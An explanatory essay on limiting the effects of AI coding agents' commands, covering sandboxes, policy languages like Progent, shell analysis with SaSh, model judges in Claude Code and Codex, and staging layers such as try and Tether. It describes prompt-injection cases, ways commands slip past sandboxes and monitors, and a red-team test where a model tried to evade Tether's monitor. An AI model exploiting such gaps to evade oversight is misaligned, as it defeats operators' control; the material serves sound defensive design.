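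An operator can reduce the harm from effects that no rule names by keeping real access keys out of the sandbox. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder for a key, and its proxy inserts the real key only in requests to approved servers. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which it doesn't do by default. NVIDIA's red team also recommends keeping secrets from the agent and supplying them only when needed.

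This arrangement relies on the proxy to check where each key goes. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a failure in Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in virtual machines and keeps their keys outside. A change to a third party's agent configuration could send keys to destinations the developer had not approved. The virtual machine was intact, but the separate protection for the keys had failed. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026.

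### What a sandbox costs

Much ordinary software needs changes to work in a sandbox. In Claude Code's sandbox, the container program Docker fails, and most database drivers cannot connect even to an allowed server because they ignore the proxy. Git can fail to switch to another version of a project if the switch would replace a protected settings file, and on macOS it cannot reach a remote project over SSH, a common method of secure login. Jest, a JavaScript test runner, may hang unless the user turns off its file watcher.

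Denying a system call can have side effects, which Garfinkel lists among the pitfalls of tools like Janus. A program that wasn't written to handle the refusal might stop halfway through a task or continue as though the operation had worked. Research on these tools continues, and *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called K23 to address their pitfalls.

Setting up a sandbox also takes work. On Linux, Claude Code needs two additional packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu block bubblewrap until an administrator adds a security profile. Running the agent inside a container can prevent either product's sandbox from starting. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if its sandbox cannot start. An operator who depends on the sandbox should turn on the setting that makes Claude Code stop instead.

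When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code may propose running it again outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve the retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves it. A user who chose not to be asked about `npm test` again may therefore have allowed the tests to run without a sandbox. The operator can turn these retries off, and probably should if the command was allowed because it would run in the sandbox.

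An operator can also permanently exclude certain commands from the sandbox. Claude Code identifies these commands by their text, so the exclusions have the same weaknesses as command lists. If an excluded command reads instructions from a project file, the agent can edit that file and have its changes run with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends granting access to one more folder or server instead, where that is enough, because the rest of the sandbox stays in place.

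The number of exceptions largely determines whether the sandbox saves effort. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in a day and 10 fail in the sandbox. The user reviews those 10 instead of all 200 and can give each more attention. If 100 fail, the problem of careless approval returns, and each approved command runs without the sandbox's limits. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives figures for how often commands fail in the sandbox.

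Both companies let users have a model review some exceptions. In Codex, a reviewing agent can examine requests to leave the sandbox or use the network, and it refuses those it considers a critical risk. If the review itself fails, the action does not run. Model review spares the user some interruptions but adds model calls, and the reviewer still has to judge a command's effects from a description.

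Some planning can remove the need for exceptions. In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, a set-up phase has network access and installs the libraries a project needs. The agent then starts with the network off by default, and Codex removes any secrets that the set-up phase used. This works well if someone knows in advance which libraries are needed, but less well if the agent's task is to find a new one.

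In its automatic mode, Claude Code can make a narrower exception for a single command. The model lists the servers it expects the command to need, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. If the second model approves, the proxy opens those servers for that command only and refuses any others that the operator has not already allowed. For the Python script, the agent would probably list none, because summarising a spreadsheet needs no network, and the update check would fail. If the agent leaves out a server that a command does need, it can propose the command again with the server added. Data can still get out if the second model approves a list that includes servers the command does not need.

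## Predicting a command's effects before it runs

A sandbox permits the same effects for every command, so it cannot distinguish a command that tidies the project folder from one that empties it. It also does not constrain commands that have to run outside it. In both cases, the policy layer needs a more accurate M(c), the set of effects it attributes to a command, before the command runs. Exact prediction is impossible in general, but a designer can improve the prediction for many commands by replacing the shell with tools whose effects are known, analysing the shell command as a program, or asking a second language model to judge the command.

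### Tools with declared effects

An agent with a narrow job, such as answering support tickets, doesn't need a shell. The developer can declare the effects of each of its tools once, and the policy layer then finds M(c) by looking up the tool's declared effects and filling in the arguments from the call.

Cedar is a language for writing access rules, and Amazon Web Services uses it in its own products. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes requests with four parts: a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action applies to) and a context, such as the time. A policy permits or forbids the requests that match its conditions. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy. Its designers intended it for ordinary multi-user applications, but an agent could be the principal and its tools the actions.

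Cedar leaves out general loops and other features that would make policies hard to analyse. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, can therefore compare two versions of a policy over every possible request. In the paper's example, a to-do application has one policy that lets every user create lists and see their own, and another that forbids interns from creating lists. If a developer merges the two into a single rule and interns can no longer see their own lists, the solver finds a request on which the old and new versions disagree. Answering such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the paper's example policies.

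The solver determines only which requests the policies permit. If the application's code for "create list" also emails the list to a manager, Cedar does not represent the email unless someone adds it to the policies' vocabulary.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies rules of this kind to agents. A single policy covering every task an agent might get would allow more than any one task needs, so Progent has a language model write a policy for each task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

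In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the second rule to posts addressed to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to obey, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email.

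Planted text could also fool the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver to compare each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P, and adopts P′ automatically only if

Calls(P′) ⊆ Calls(P)

where Calls(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. Any other change needs approval from a person or from an automatic setting that the operator chooses. Only 6 per cent of the updates in one set of tests needed it.

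Those tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent without making the agent noticeably less useful. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. For these results, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies in AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

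*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The remaining failures on ASB support this objection. Most of them involved a harmful tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one, so a policy based on descriptions had little basis for telling them apart. The paper also objects that hostile text in a tool's results may lead an update to loosen the policies. The approval step prevents this only if whoever approves the update notices the problem.

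Shi and colleagues check tool calls because all of an agent's external effects occur through them. But an agent's possible effects can grow even as its allowed calls shrink. Suppose a policy lets an agent edit test files and run `npm test`. The agent adds a test that deletes records from a database, and the policy then narrows to allow only `npm test`. The solver correctly reports a narrowing, although the agent can now delete records by running `npm test`, which it couldn't do before the edit. This problem hardly arises with AgentDojo's tools, which do things like send a message or book a hotel, so Progent's results may not carry over to coding agents.

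### What is lost when the agent keeps a shell

A coding agent without a shell would need a separate tool for every compiler, package manager and test runner. Somebody would have to write and maintain each tool, and the agent could not combine programs in ways the developer had not anticipated. Even then, a "run tests" tool would still have whatever effects the tests have.

If the operator keeps the shell alongside the structured tools, the shell's declaration has to include every effect a program could have. The structured tools' declarations then add little protection, because the agent can produce the same effects through the shell.

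A policy layer can still inspect the code that an agent passes to a general-purpose tool. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, some checks and an action. Whenever the agent calls a Python interpreter, one rule checks whether the code requests an address outside a trusted list and whether the code outputs anything. If both are true, the system asks the user. The checks are short programs that read the source code, and they take about three milliseconds.

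Wang and colleagues tested their rules with 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. They flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, but none of those programs contained the requested flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs. The researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless. All the requests were risky, so the test does not show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

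OpenAI's o1 language model also wrote rules based on a tenth of the cases, and these caught 87 per cent of the risky code in the rest. Some rules were too specific to their examples. A rule about deleting important configuration files, for instance, might cover only the files named in the examples.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that data-flow analysis, which traces where a program's values come from and where they go, would make the checks more accurate. Without it, a rule that checks for an untrusted address could miss one that the program assembles from several pieces. In the spreadsheet example, there would be nothing to inspect, because the call contained only the script's name.

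### Effects in a function's type

A declared effect helps only if the declaration is true, and a type-and-effect system makes a compiler check that it is. In most programming languages, a function's type describes the values it accepts and returns. A type-and-effect system adds to that type the effects the function may have. If the function's code could have any other effect, the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

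Melicher, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded Abstract Effects*, designed such a system for a language called Wyvern. In one of their examples, a database component reads files and uses the network. Its developer can combine these into a single effect:

db.Query = {file.Read, network.Access}

A function that queries the database needs only db.Query in its type. To enforce a network ban, a policy layer could replace db.Query with its definition, which includes network.Access. The definition works like Thielscher's causal rules, because one statement covers every function that uses the database. If a new version of the component also wrote to a file, the compiler would reject that version until the developer added the file-writing effect.

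The developer can also hide the definition, so that the component can change without affecting the programs that use it. A policy layer could then no longer determine whether a query uses the network. As a compromise, Wyvern lets the developer publish an upper bound, a set that contains every effect the query can have. The set may also include effects the query does not have, which is safe for rules that forbid an effect. Wyvern can also distinguish a query to a local database from one across the network, since each database object has its own effects.

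A function's effects sometimes depend on what another program passes to it. Melicher and colleagues describe a function that applies a generator to every item in a list and has whatever effects the generator has. A test runner could similarly be typed, accurately, as having the effects of the tests it runs, but a policy layer couldn't use that type to predict those effects unless the tests had effect types too.

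Few real programs have effect annotations. According to Melicher and colleagues, the only effect system in wide use is Java's checked exceptions, which cover errors and which many people regard as problematic. An operator could require an agent to write its own scripts in a language like Wyvern, but could not require the same of the compilers and libraries the project already uses. When a Wyvern program calls code in another language, the compiler attaches a single general effect to the call. A library can describe the call more precisely, for example as a file read, but the compiler cannot inspect the foreign code to confirm the description.

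### An exact model of the shell

Analysing existing shell commands requires an exact account of what the shell does with them. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) provides one for the shell defined by POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems. A formal semantics is a set of rules that determines, for any command and any state of the shell, what the shell does next. Greenberg and Blatt's semantics, Smoosh, also works as a shell, so they could test it. On three test suites, it followed the standard more closely than seven other shells, and they found bugs in several of those shells and in the standard itself.

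Two features make the shell unusually hard to model. Most languages evaluate an expression by evaluating its parts, but the shell expands text in four stages. For example, if the variable `x` contains `a b`, then `ls $x` lists two files, while `ls "$x"` looks for one file with a space in its name. Expansion can also run further commands, whose text the shell must expand too. The shell's basic operations are also system calls, such as starting a process or opening a file, so an exact model could include much of the operating system.

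Greenberg and Blatt therefore made the operating system a replaceable part of Smoosh. Smoosh can make real system calls or simulate them, and in the simulated mode a user can watch each stage of a command's expansion without running the command. A policy layer could use the same method to compare its rules with the arguments a program will receive, if it has the right values for the variables and file names. The simulation would also have to match the shell installed on the computer, since the relevant parts of the standard describe behaviour as "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times.

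Smoosh does not model the programs that the shell starts. For example, it can determine that the shell will start Python with a certain file name, but it has no rules for what Python then does.

### SaSh, an analyser for shell scripts

To predict a whole script's effects, an analyser also needs descriptions of the programs the script runs. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, presents SaSh, which looks for harmful behaviour in scripts before they run. SaSh is a working, tested version of the kind of analysis Lazarek proposed in 2025.

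SaSh uses symbolic execution. It goes through the script with symbols in place of unknown values, and at each branch it records what must be true for the script to take each path. An SMT solver then determines whether a path can lead to harm.

Each external command has a specification, written by hand, of the form

φ → ⟨S, F⟩

where φ is what should be true before the command runs, S is what is true if it succeeds, and F is what is true if it fails. For the deletion program `rm` and a path p, φ requires p to be a file that the script has already read, since deleting an unread file may lose data. S states that p no longer exists, and F adds no information. An option that deletes folders selects a different specification, in which p may also be a folder.

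SaSh makes several simplifications to keep the analysis manageable. It represents the file system as a table that marks each path as a file, a folder or deleted, and records whether the script has read it. It describes expanded text only by its known beginning, its known end and the number of separate words it might become. It assumes that a command either succeeds or fails as a whole, and considers failure only where the script's logic depends on it. It analyzes branches that contain destructive commands first.

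The Steam updater, which could delete a user's files when a variable was empty, shows how these parts work together.

1. The script stores the location of Steam's folder in a variable. SaSh gives the variable an unknown value, x.
2. To find the location, the script tries to change to a folder whose name depends on how the user started the updater. SaSh cannot determine whether that folder exists.
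3. SaSh therefore follows two paths. If the change succeeds, x is the folder's path. If it fails, x is empty.
4. Hundreds of lines later, the script deletes everything in the folder x. The specification of `rm` states that these files no longer exist afterwards.
5. SaSh has a rule against deleting critical paths. On the path where x is empty, the deletion starts from the top of the file system, and the solver confirms that this can happen.

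SaSh found the bug in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds. Lazarek and colleagues then changed the script to delete files only if x is not empty. The dangerous path can no longer reach the deletion, and SaSh no longer gives the warning. The current release of ShellCheck gives the same warning for both versions of the script.

The main test set contained 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. SaSh found 115 of them, each within a minute and 97 within a second, while ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42. When the researchers rewrote some scripts to look different but keep the same 42 bugs, SaSh found all 42 and ShellCheck found none. SaSh also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, whose maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

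These results probably overstate somewhat how well SaSh works, because Lazarek and colleagues chose the eight kinds of bug it looks for after reviewing the same test scripts. The new bugs are better evidence that the method works on other scripts. The paper also reports no false positives, but only in the sense that SaSh stopped warning about each bug after someone fixed it. Lazarek and colleagues ran SaSh on another 119 correct scripts only to measure its speed. It finished 110 within a minute, and three were still unfinished after an hour.

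The one bug SaSh missed was in a Debian installation script. When a user asked for a list of required packages, the script would print the list and then delete the folder the user had named. SaSh has specifications for deletion but no general rule against deleting a folder the user supplies, because many scripts do this on purpose. By the earlier test, this was a missing rule rather than a modelling gap.

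### Using SaSh as a policy layer

SaSh treats a command without a specification as having no effects. This is reasonable for a tool that helps developers find bugs, because warning about every unfamiliar program would make it useless. In a policy layer, the same default would set M(c) = ∅ for the programs that nobody has studied. SaSh would attribute no effects to the Python script in the spreadsheet example. Even a specification could not describe the script's network connection, because SaSh's language for effects covers little beyond files and command input and output.

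A policy layer should refuse the command, ask a person or use a stricter sandbox when a specification is missing or the analysis runs out of time. How often it must do so depends partly on how many programs have specifications. If specifications cover 95 per cent of the programs that scripts use, and the missing ones are spread at random, about 40 per cent of scripts that use ten different programs will include at least one without a specification, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.4. SaSh has a small library of specifications, and its developers suggest that volunteers or automatic methods could extend it.

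A policy layer also has an advantage over SaSh, which had to consider every way a user might start the Steam updater. Because a policy layer checks a command just before it runs on a particular computer, it can read the current folder and many of the variables, which leaves fewer cases to consider. A tutorial at POPL (2026), a programming languages conference, taught participants to combine advance analysis with run-time checks in a similar way to find disastrous deletions.

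### A language model as judge

A language model can judge a command that has no specification. It may have learned what the program does from documentation in its training data, and it can compare the command with the user's request. In the Debian case, it might flag the deletion of a folder because the user had asked only for a list of packages.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a judge of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks tool calls for dangers such as mass deletion and sorts them into allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that the mode would become the default on several plans, and said it had caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's own testing.

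According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, some actions bypass the classifier. Explicit allow and deny rules take effect first, and Claude Code automatically approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder. Claude Code suspends rules that allow any Python command or any script run through a package manager, so that these broad rules don't bypass the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries something else.

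OpenAI's Codex uses a judge for fewer actions. Under OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex sends a command for review only if the sandbox doesn't already permit it. When Codex asks to go beyond the sandbox, OpenAI says the reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. The reviewing agent is supposed to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials and causing serious irreversible damage.

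The two companies also give their judges different roles. Anthropic presents auto mode as a middle course between approving every action by hand and skipping permission checks altogether. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, another way to reduce the number of prompts, as safe but high-maintenance. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a configuration that requires both the sandbox and a managed network policy, and adds the reviewer to them. If a judge wrongly allows a command, a sandbox that still applies can limit the damage, but a command that Codex's reviewer lets out of the sandbox loses that protection.

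### What the judge cannot read

Suppose a user asks the agent to remove old log files, and the agent proposes to run `python clean.py`. The judge can compare the command with the request, and the script's name fits. But the command line does not show what the script contains, what the variables it reads are set to, or whether the log folder is a link to somewhere else.

A designer could give the judge more to read, but the extra text might contain an attacker's instructions. According to the personal website, Claude Code's classifier does not receive the agent's own explanations or the results of its tool calls, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence it directly. It does receive the project's instruction file. Leaving out tool results also removes facts that a prediction may need. If the agent has just read `clean.py`, the script's text is in a tool result, so the classifier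 cannot read it. If the agent wrote the script with a tool call, the text was an argument to that call, and the classifier may have it.

One remedy would be for ordinary software to resolve the path, list the variables, report which addresses appear in the script, and give the judge these facts in a fixed form. This would leave an attacker less room for persuasive text, although file names and addresses can contain text too.

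Even when a model judge has all the facts, its answer is an estimate. It may give different answers for two equivalent commands, and correcting one answer does not guarantee that the next will be right. A specification of `rm` gives the same answer each time, and a person can fix an error in it.

### Unknown programs, changing state and deferred effects

| | Structured tools | Shell analysis | Language-model judge |
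|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown program | The agent cannot call it | SaSh assumes no effects | The judge estimates from the name, the context and what it learned in training |
| State at run time | The policy layer has the arguments and any state the designer adds | The analyser can consider many states at once | The judge has only the state in its input |
| Deferred effects | The developer has to declare them | The analyser follows later commands in the same script | The judge may recognise familiar cases |

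Structured tools are the most reliable of the three for unknown programs, because nothing runs without a declaration. They are also the most restrictive, and they don't work for an agent that has to try a new library. A judge suits that agent better if a sandbox limits the damage from a wrong estimate.

When a command's effects depend on the system's state, shell analysis has an advantage over structured tools and judges because it can report a condition for the policy layer to check, such as "this deletes everything if the variable is empty". Structured tools and judges mostly work from one description of the call. All three can be wrong if another program changes a file or variable between the check and the run, so the policy layer should check as late as it can.

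All three approaches have difficulty with deferred effects because these depend on programs outside the command. A tool's developer can declare that saving a report causes an upload, but that is true only on computers where a synchronisation client copies the folder. An effect type covers only what a function does while it runs. SaSh treats a background command as though it ran in the foreground, and does not model an editor or scheduler that reads the script's files later.

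A judge can sometimes do better, because it may recognise that a file is an instruction to another program. In an example from Anthropic's *auto mode config*, auto mode normally allows pushing code to a shared project, but the classifier also checks the contents. It blocks a change that would send secrets elsewhere when an automatic build or deployment system later runs the code.

But a judge can catch a write's deferred effect only if it reviews the write. The complaints report in the synchronised folder would reach neither company's judge, because Claude Code automatically approves ordinary edits in the working folder and Codex does not review writes that the sandbox permits. Sending every write to a judge would fix this, but it would require a model call for each edit, and the judge would still need information about which folders the computer synchronises.

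A designer can combine the methods by using structured tools for frequent actions with serious consequences, shell analysis for lines whose programs all have specifications, and a judge for the rest, inside a sandbox. Some effects would still be impossible to predict. If a script downloads a list of files to delete, neither the analyser nor the judge can identify those files in advance, because the list is not on the computer until the script runs.

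## Running a command in a staging layer and inspecting its effects

A staging layer provides a temporary copy of the files for a command to run on, and a monitor records what changes. The policy layer then either commits the changes, which makes them permanent, or discards them. If a script deletes files in the copy, for example, the policy layer can check which ones before deciding whether to delete the real ones.

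Let O(c,s) be the effects that the staging layer records when command c runs in state s. If the policy layer uses O(c,s) as its model of the command, the modelling gap becomes

G(c,s) = E(c,s) \ O(c,s)

which contains only the effects that the layer fails to record. Nobody has to study the program beforehand. The policy layer also keeps the results of the very run it inspected, so a script cannot behave well in a trial and differently in a second, real run.

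### Isolated program execution

In 2003, Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar proposed this method for trying untrusted software. Their Linux system, Alcatraz, intercepted a program's file operations and sent every change to a "modification cache" hidden from other programs. If the program later read a file it had changed, it received the changed version, so it could keep running as if the change had taken effect. At the end, the user saw a list of changed files, could open them with ordinary software, and chose to commit or discard them.

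*Alcatraz*, a longer paper by Liang, Sun and colleagues that combines this work with later research, calls the principle one-way isolation. The program can read the computer's real files, but its changes stay inside the isolated environment. A virtual machine isolates in both directions, so someone first has to reproduce the user's files and settings inside it.

Alcatraz redirects file writes to private copies, because a program that saves a file and then reads it back would fail if the write were refused. It refuses only operations for which it has no private copy, such as loading a module into the kernel. A version that needed no administrator rights roughly doubled running times, while one inside the kernel typically added less than 10 per cent.

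According to the web page for Alcatraz, a Stony Brook University tool, users don't have to define correct or safe behaviour in advance because they can judge the results. A contributor to the Secure Coding mailing list objected that users find it hard to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. The objection is fair when a person is reviewing an unfamiliar settings file. It applies less to a rule such as "no changes outside the project folder", which a policy layer can check from the paths alone.

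Liang and colleagues point out that an untrusted program could interfere with the inspection by changing the settings of the user's viewing software, which might then display the results inaccurately. They recommend running the viewer outside the staging layer, with read-only access to its contents.

### When a commit is safe

Other programs keep using the real files while the command runs. Suppose an agent's script reads a price list at 10:00 and starts writing invoices. If a colleague corrects the list at 10:01 and the policy layer commits the invoices at 10:02, the invoices will have the old prices.

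To prevent this, Liang and colleagues require the result to be the same as if the whole run had taken place at the moment of the commit. This holds if, for every file f that the command read,

last change to f outside the layer < first read of f inside it

The price list fails the test because it was changed at 10:01, after the script first read it at 10:00. The user can then discard the invoices, run the script again, or resolve the conflict by hand. Running it again usually works if the outside change was rare. The test adds little overhead, since the operating system already stores the time of each file's last change and the staging layer only has to record when each file was first read.

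Databases use a looser criterion, serializability, which accepts a result if it matches running the two sets of actions one after the other, in either order. Liang and colleagues rejected it because it can destroy edits the user has just approved. For example, the command might edit a file while someone deletes the original. If the command had run first, the deletion would have removed the edited file, so serializability permits a commit that leaves the file deleted.

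Alcatraz's criterion for detecting conflicts can be too strict. It counts adding a line to a log as reading the file and then writing it, so it may treat two programs that each add a line as conflicting, even though the lines could be added in either order. Alcatraz can merge such additions automatically, but for ordinary text files it prompts the user.

### Semisolates and the tool try

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents `try`, a tool that brings staging to current versions of Linux without changing the operating system or requiring administrator rights. A user puts `try` in front of a command to create a partly isolated environment, which the paper calls a semisolate.

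1. It places a union file system, OverlayFS, over each top-level folder. OverlayFS combines a lower folder, which holds the real files, and an upper folder, which starts empty, into one view.
2. It starts the command in new namespaces, where the command finds this combined view in place of the usual file system.
3. When the command reads an unchanged file, the contents come from the lower folder. When it changes a file, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper folder and changes the copy. When it deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker in the upper folder that hides the original.
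4. After the command ends, `try` goes through the upper folder and lists each path as added, modified or deleted.
5. The user applies all the changes, some of them or none. To apply them, `try` moves the new files to their real locations and deletes the files that have markers.

In one of the paper's examples, a clean-up script written by a language model can fail much as the Steam updater did. Under `try`, the user sees a list of top-level folders marked "deleted" and can refuse to apply the changes.

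OverlayFS stores each changed file under its own path, so if a command writes through a link, the list of changed files should include the link's target. Several of the approval prompts that Wiz tested did not show that target.

A user can also hide chosen files from the command, cut off its network access, or record the order in which it used files. `try` makes this record by tracing system calls. To save time, it mostly traces calls that open files, not every later read or write. The record includes failed attempts to open missing files, because the command might behave differently if those files are created later.

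One semisolate can start from the uncommitted changes of another. An agent could therefore edit code, build it and run the tests as separate commands, and the policy layer could then make one decision about the combined result. Committing only part of a result is riskier because the user's choices can conflict. For example, `try` issues a warning if the user accepts a new file but rejects the new folder that contains it.

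### Tests, costs and limits of try

Lamprou and colleagues ran 25 workloads, five for each of five uses. They compared the output and the entire file system after running each workload with and without `try`, and found no differences when `try` committed the changes. The time `try` added varied much more.

| Workload | Compared with | Time taken under `try` |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts from a language model | Running them directly | 1.1 to 1.9 times as long |
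| Shell programs, with dependencies recorded | Running them directly | 1.0 to 1.7 times |
| Git commits that start hooks | Running them directly | 1.0 to 1.3 times |
| Short standard commands, with tracing | Running them directly | 1.7 to 8.3 times |
| Dry runs | The command's own dry-run mode | 4.9 to 82.6 times |

A dry-run mode reports what a command would do without doing it. These runs averaged 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.26 seconds for `try`, so the large ratios in the last row reflect an average difference of only 0.23 seconds.

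Much of the time overhead is fixed. A command that did almost nothing took 165 milliseconds, mostly for setup and cleanup, so an agent that runs 200 short commands in a day would lose about half a minute. The overhead is larger for commands that create many files. One that wrote 10,000 small files took 11 seconds, of which `try` spent 6.3 closing the semisolate.

The dry-run tests also showed that inspecting a program's effects can be better than relying on its own log. When Lamprou and colleagues did a logged dry run of rsync, a program that copies files, the log left out some effects. `try` found them because it ran rsync in full and then inspected the files.

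Lamprou and colleagues intend `try` to protect against mistakes and accidents, and they exclude malicious programs written to get around it. It would therefore not be enough on its own for an agent that may be following a stranger's instructions. Some programs may also behave differently in a semisolate than on the real computer, because a command there appears to have administrator rights and can ignore write permissions, but cannot switch to another user's account or send signals to processes outside.

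The commit procedure that the paper describes replaces the old file with the new one. It does not check for changes made outside the staging layer in the meantime, as Alcatraz does, so a policy layer that uses `try` on a busy computer should add this check.

People who used `try` often discarded a command's changes if the command had written outside the expected folder or changed more files than they expected. A policy layer could apply both tests automatically. For long lists of changes, `try` has an add-on that uses a language model to write a summary, with the most important changes first. The summary may be easier to read, but it can leave out changes.

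### How Isolate observes a command

Isolate, the observing component of Google DeepMind's Tether, extends `try` to enforce policies on an agent. It runs each command in an OverlayFS layer, traces the command's system calls, and sends all outgoing network traffic through a proxy on the same computer.

When the command makes a request, the proxy holds it and records its destination, along with its contents if it can read them. Isolate works out what the command has done so far, and the policy layer decides whether the proxy forwards or drops the request. The command can then receive a reply and continue. When the command finishes, Tether commits the file changes only if the policy allows every action.

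A single command may make thousands of system calls, while an operator's policy refers to actions like copying or uploading a file. Sistla and colleagues connect the two in four stages. Isolate first reconstructs which process started which, and which file or pipe each process was using. It then records the set of files each process has read. When one process sends data to another through a pipe, Isolate also passes the sender's set to the receiver.

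For network traffic, system calls contain only a numerical address, so Isolate gets the server's name from the proxy's record. It reports both to the policy layer so that a false name cannot hide the real address. It also removes routine reads that every program makes when it starts, and it groups reads of standard system folders. Otherwise, listing all the files on a computer could produce hundreds of separate actions.

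The resulting action depends on what the process has already read.

| What the process does | Files it has read | Abstract action |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to file B | None | Write to B |
| Writes to file B | A | Copy A to B |
| Writes to file B | Several | Combine those files into B |
| Prints a result | A | A enters the agent's context |
| Contacts a server | None | Send data to the server |
| Contacts a server | A | Upload A to the server |
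| Saves a server's reply in B | Any | Download into B |

The second row contains the over-approximation described earlier. If a process reads file A and then writes file B, Isolate treats the write as copying A into B.

A program that reads one file and then writes another counts as having copied the first into the second. Comparing the two files would not show whether it did, because the program may have compressed, translated or encrypted the contents. A script that reads the customer complaints and writes only today's date to another file therefore counts as having copied the complaints.

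The update check in the spreadsheet example has the same problem. If the library contacts its server after the script has read the spreadsheet, Isolate reports an upload of the spreadsheet, even if the request contains only a version number. This makes no difference under a complete network ban, but it causes a false alarm under a policy that permits connections and protects the spreadsheet.

### Testing the translation

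If Isolate fails to report a copy, Tether may later allow an upload it should refuse, even if its policy is sound. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation in two ways.

In the first test, a program generated random workflows, each a sequence of file operations with a known correct list of abstract actions. It then turned each workflow into a real script, randomly choosing how to carry out each step. For example, a copy might use the standard copying program, a chain of several programs, or a direct transfer inside the kernel. Isolate ran the script and produced its own list of actions. Sistla and colleagues applied the same policy to both lists and compared the decisions and the final security state (Tether's record of which data is sensitive).

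This tests the right thing, because a correct translation should not depend on how a script copies a file. But the generator can use only the methods its programmers included, and they may have left out the same methods they overlooked when they wrote Isolate. An error can also go unnoticed if it changes neither the decision nor the final state. Sistla and colleagues do not report how many workflows they ran or how many passed.

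For the second test, they instructed a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past the monitor in a simulated environment. In five of the ten tasks, the model tried to send a protected file to a fake address, and in the other five it tried to change protected files. Each task ran for up to 15 rounds, and each round for up to 30 executed turns or 20 refusals. A second model screened out any type of action that Tether does not claim to cover.

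The attacks succeeded in 40 per cent of cases against the first version of Tether. Sistla and colleagues attributed the successes to omissions in Isolate's tracing and fixed them, and by the third version the rate was zero. They argue that a programmer can permanently fix each omission of this kind, but not a model judge's mistakes.

That is an advantage, but zero successes in ten tasks is weak evidence that no omissions remain. If each task counts as one trial, an attacker with a 20 per cent chance of success on each would fail all ten about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The same model also carried out all the attacks, and a more capable one might find gaps that it missed.

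### Requests already sent

Discarding a staging layer restores the computer's files, but it cannot unsend a message. Suppose a release script publishes a new version of a package, records the version number in the project, and then tries to change a protected file. The policy permits the first two steps and refuses the third. Tether discards the file changes, but the package is already public, so the project's files contain no record of a release that other people can download.

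A designer could hold every request until the command finishes. Liang and colleagues suggest this for email, with a proxy that accepts messages immediately but delivers them only after the commit. This approach fails when the program needs a reply, such as when logging in to a service or downloading a library. The proxy then has to forward the request before anyone can inspect the rest of the run.

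Alcatraz can also let programs query services that only provide information, because a query doesn't change anything on the service. But a query can carry a secret to whoever runs the service. Liang and colleagues set this problem aside because they wanted to protect the computer from changes, not keep its contents private.

The policy layer may not be able to read a request even while the proxy holds it. Isolate currently decrypts web traffic only for the services that Sistla and colleagues simulated in their experiments. With a real encrypted site, the policy layer could check the destination but could not distinguish a search from an order to delete an account. A proxy that decrypts the traffic would fix this.

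Even when the full contents of a request are known, its effects depend on the service that receives it. The service may charge a card, notify a customer or start a job on another computer, and none of these changes appears in the staging layer. For operations such as publishing or paying, an operator would do better to provide a separate tool with declared effects and ask a person for approval before each use.

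### Background processes and databases

Coding agents often start a local server with one command and test it with the next. Isolate stops tracing when the foreground command ends. It pauses any process still running, then resumes or ends it according to the policy layer's decision. A resumed process can act without being traced, so Sistla and colleagues let a policy forbid background processes. Under such a policy, the agent has to start the server and run the tests in a single command. Tracing every process in the container would make this restriction unnecessary, and Sistla and colleagues propose it as future work.

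Database servers are harder to stage because they usually start before the agent does. When the agent's command sends a query, the server changes its own files outside the staging layer, so discarding the layer doesn't undo those changes. If the command directly opens a database stored in a single file, the layer captures the change and can discard it, but it records only that the file was modified, not which rows changed.

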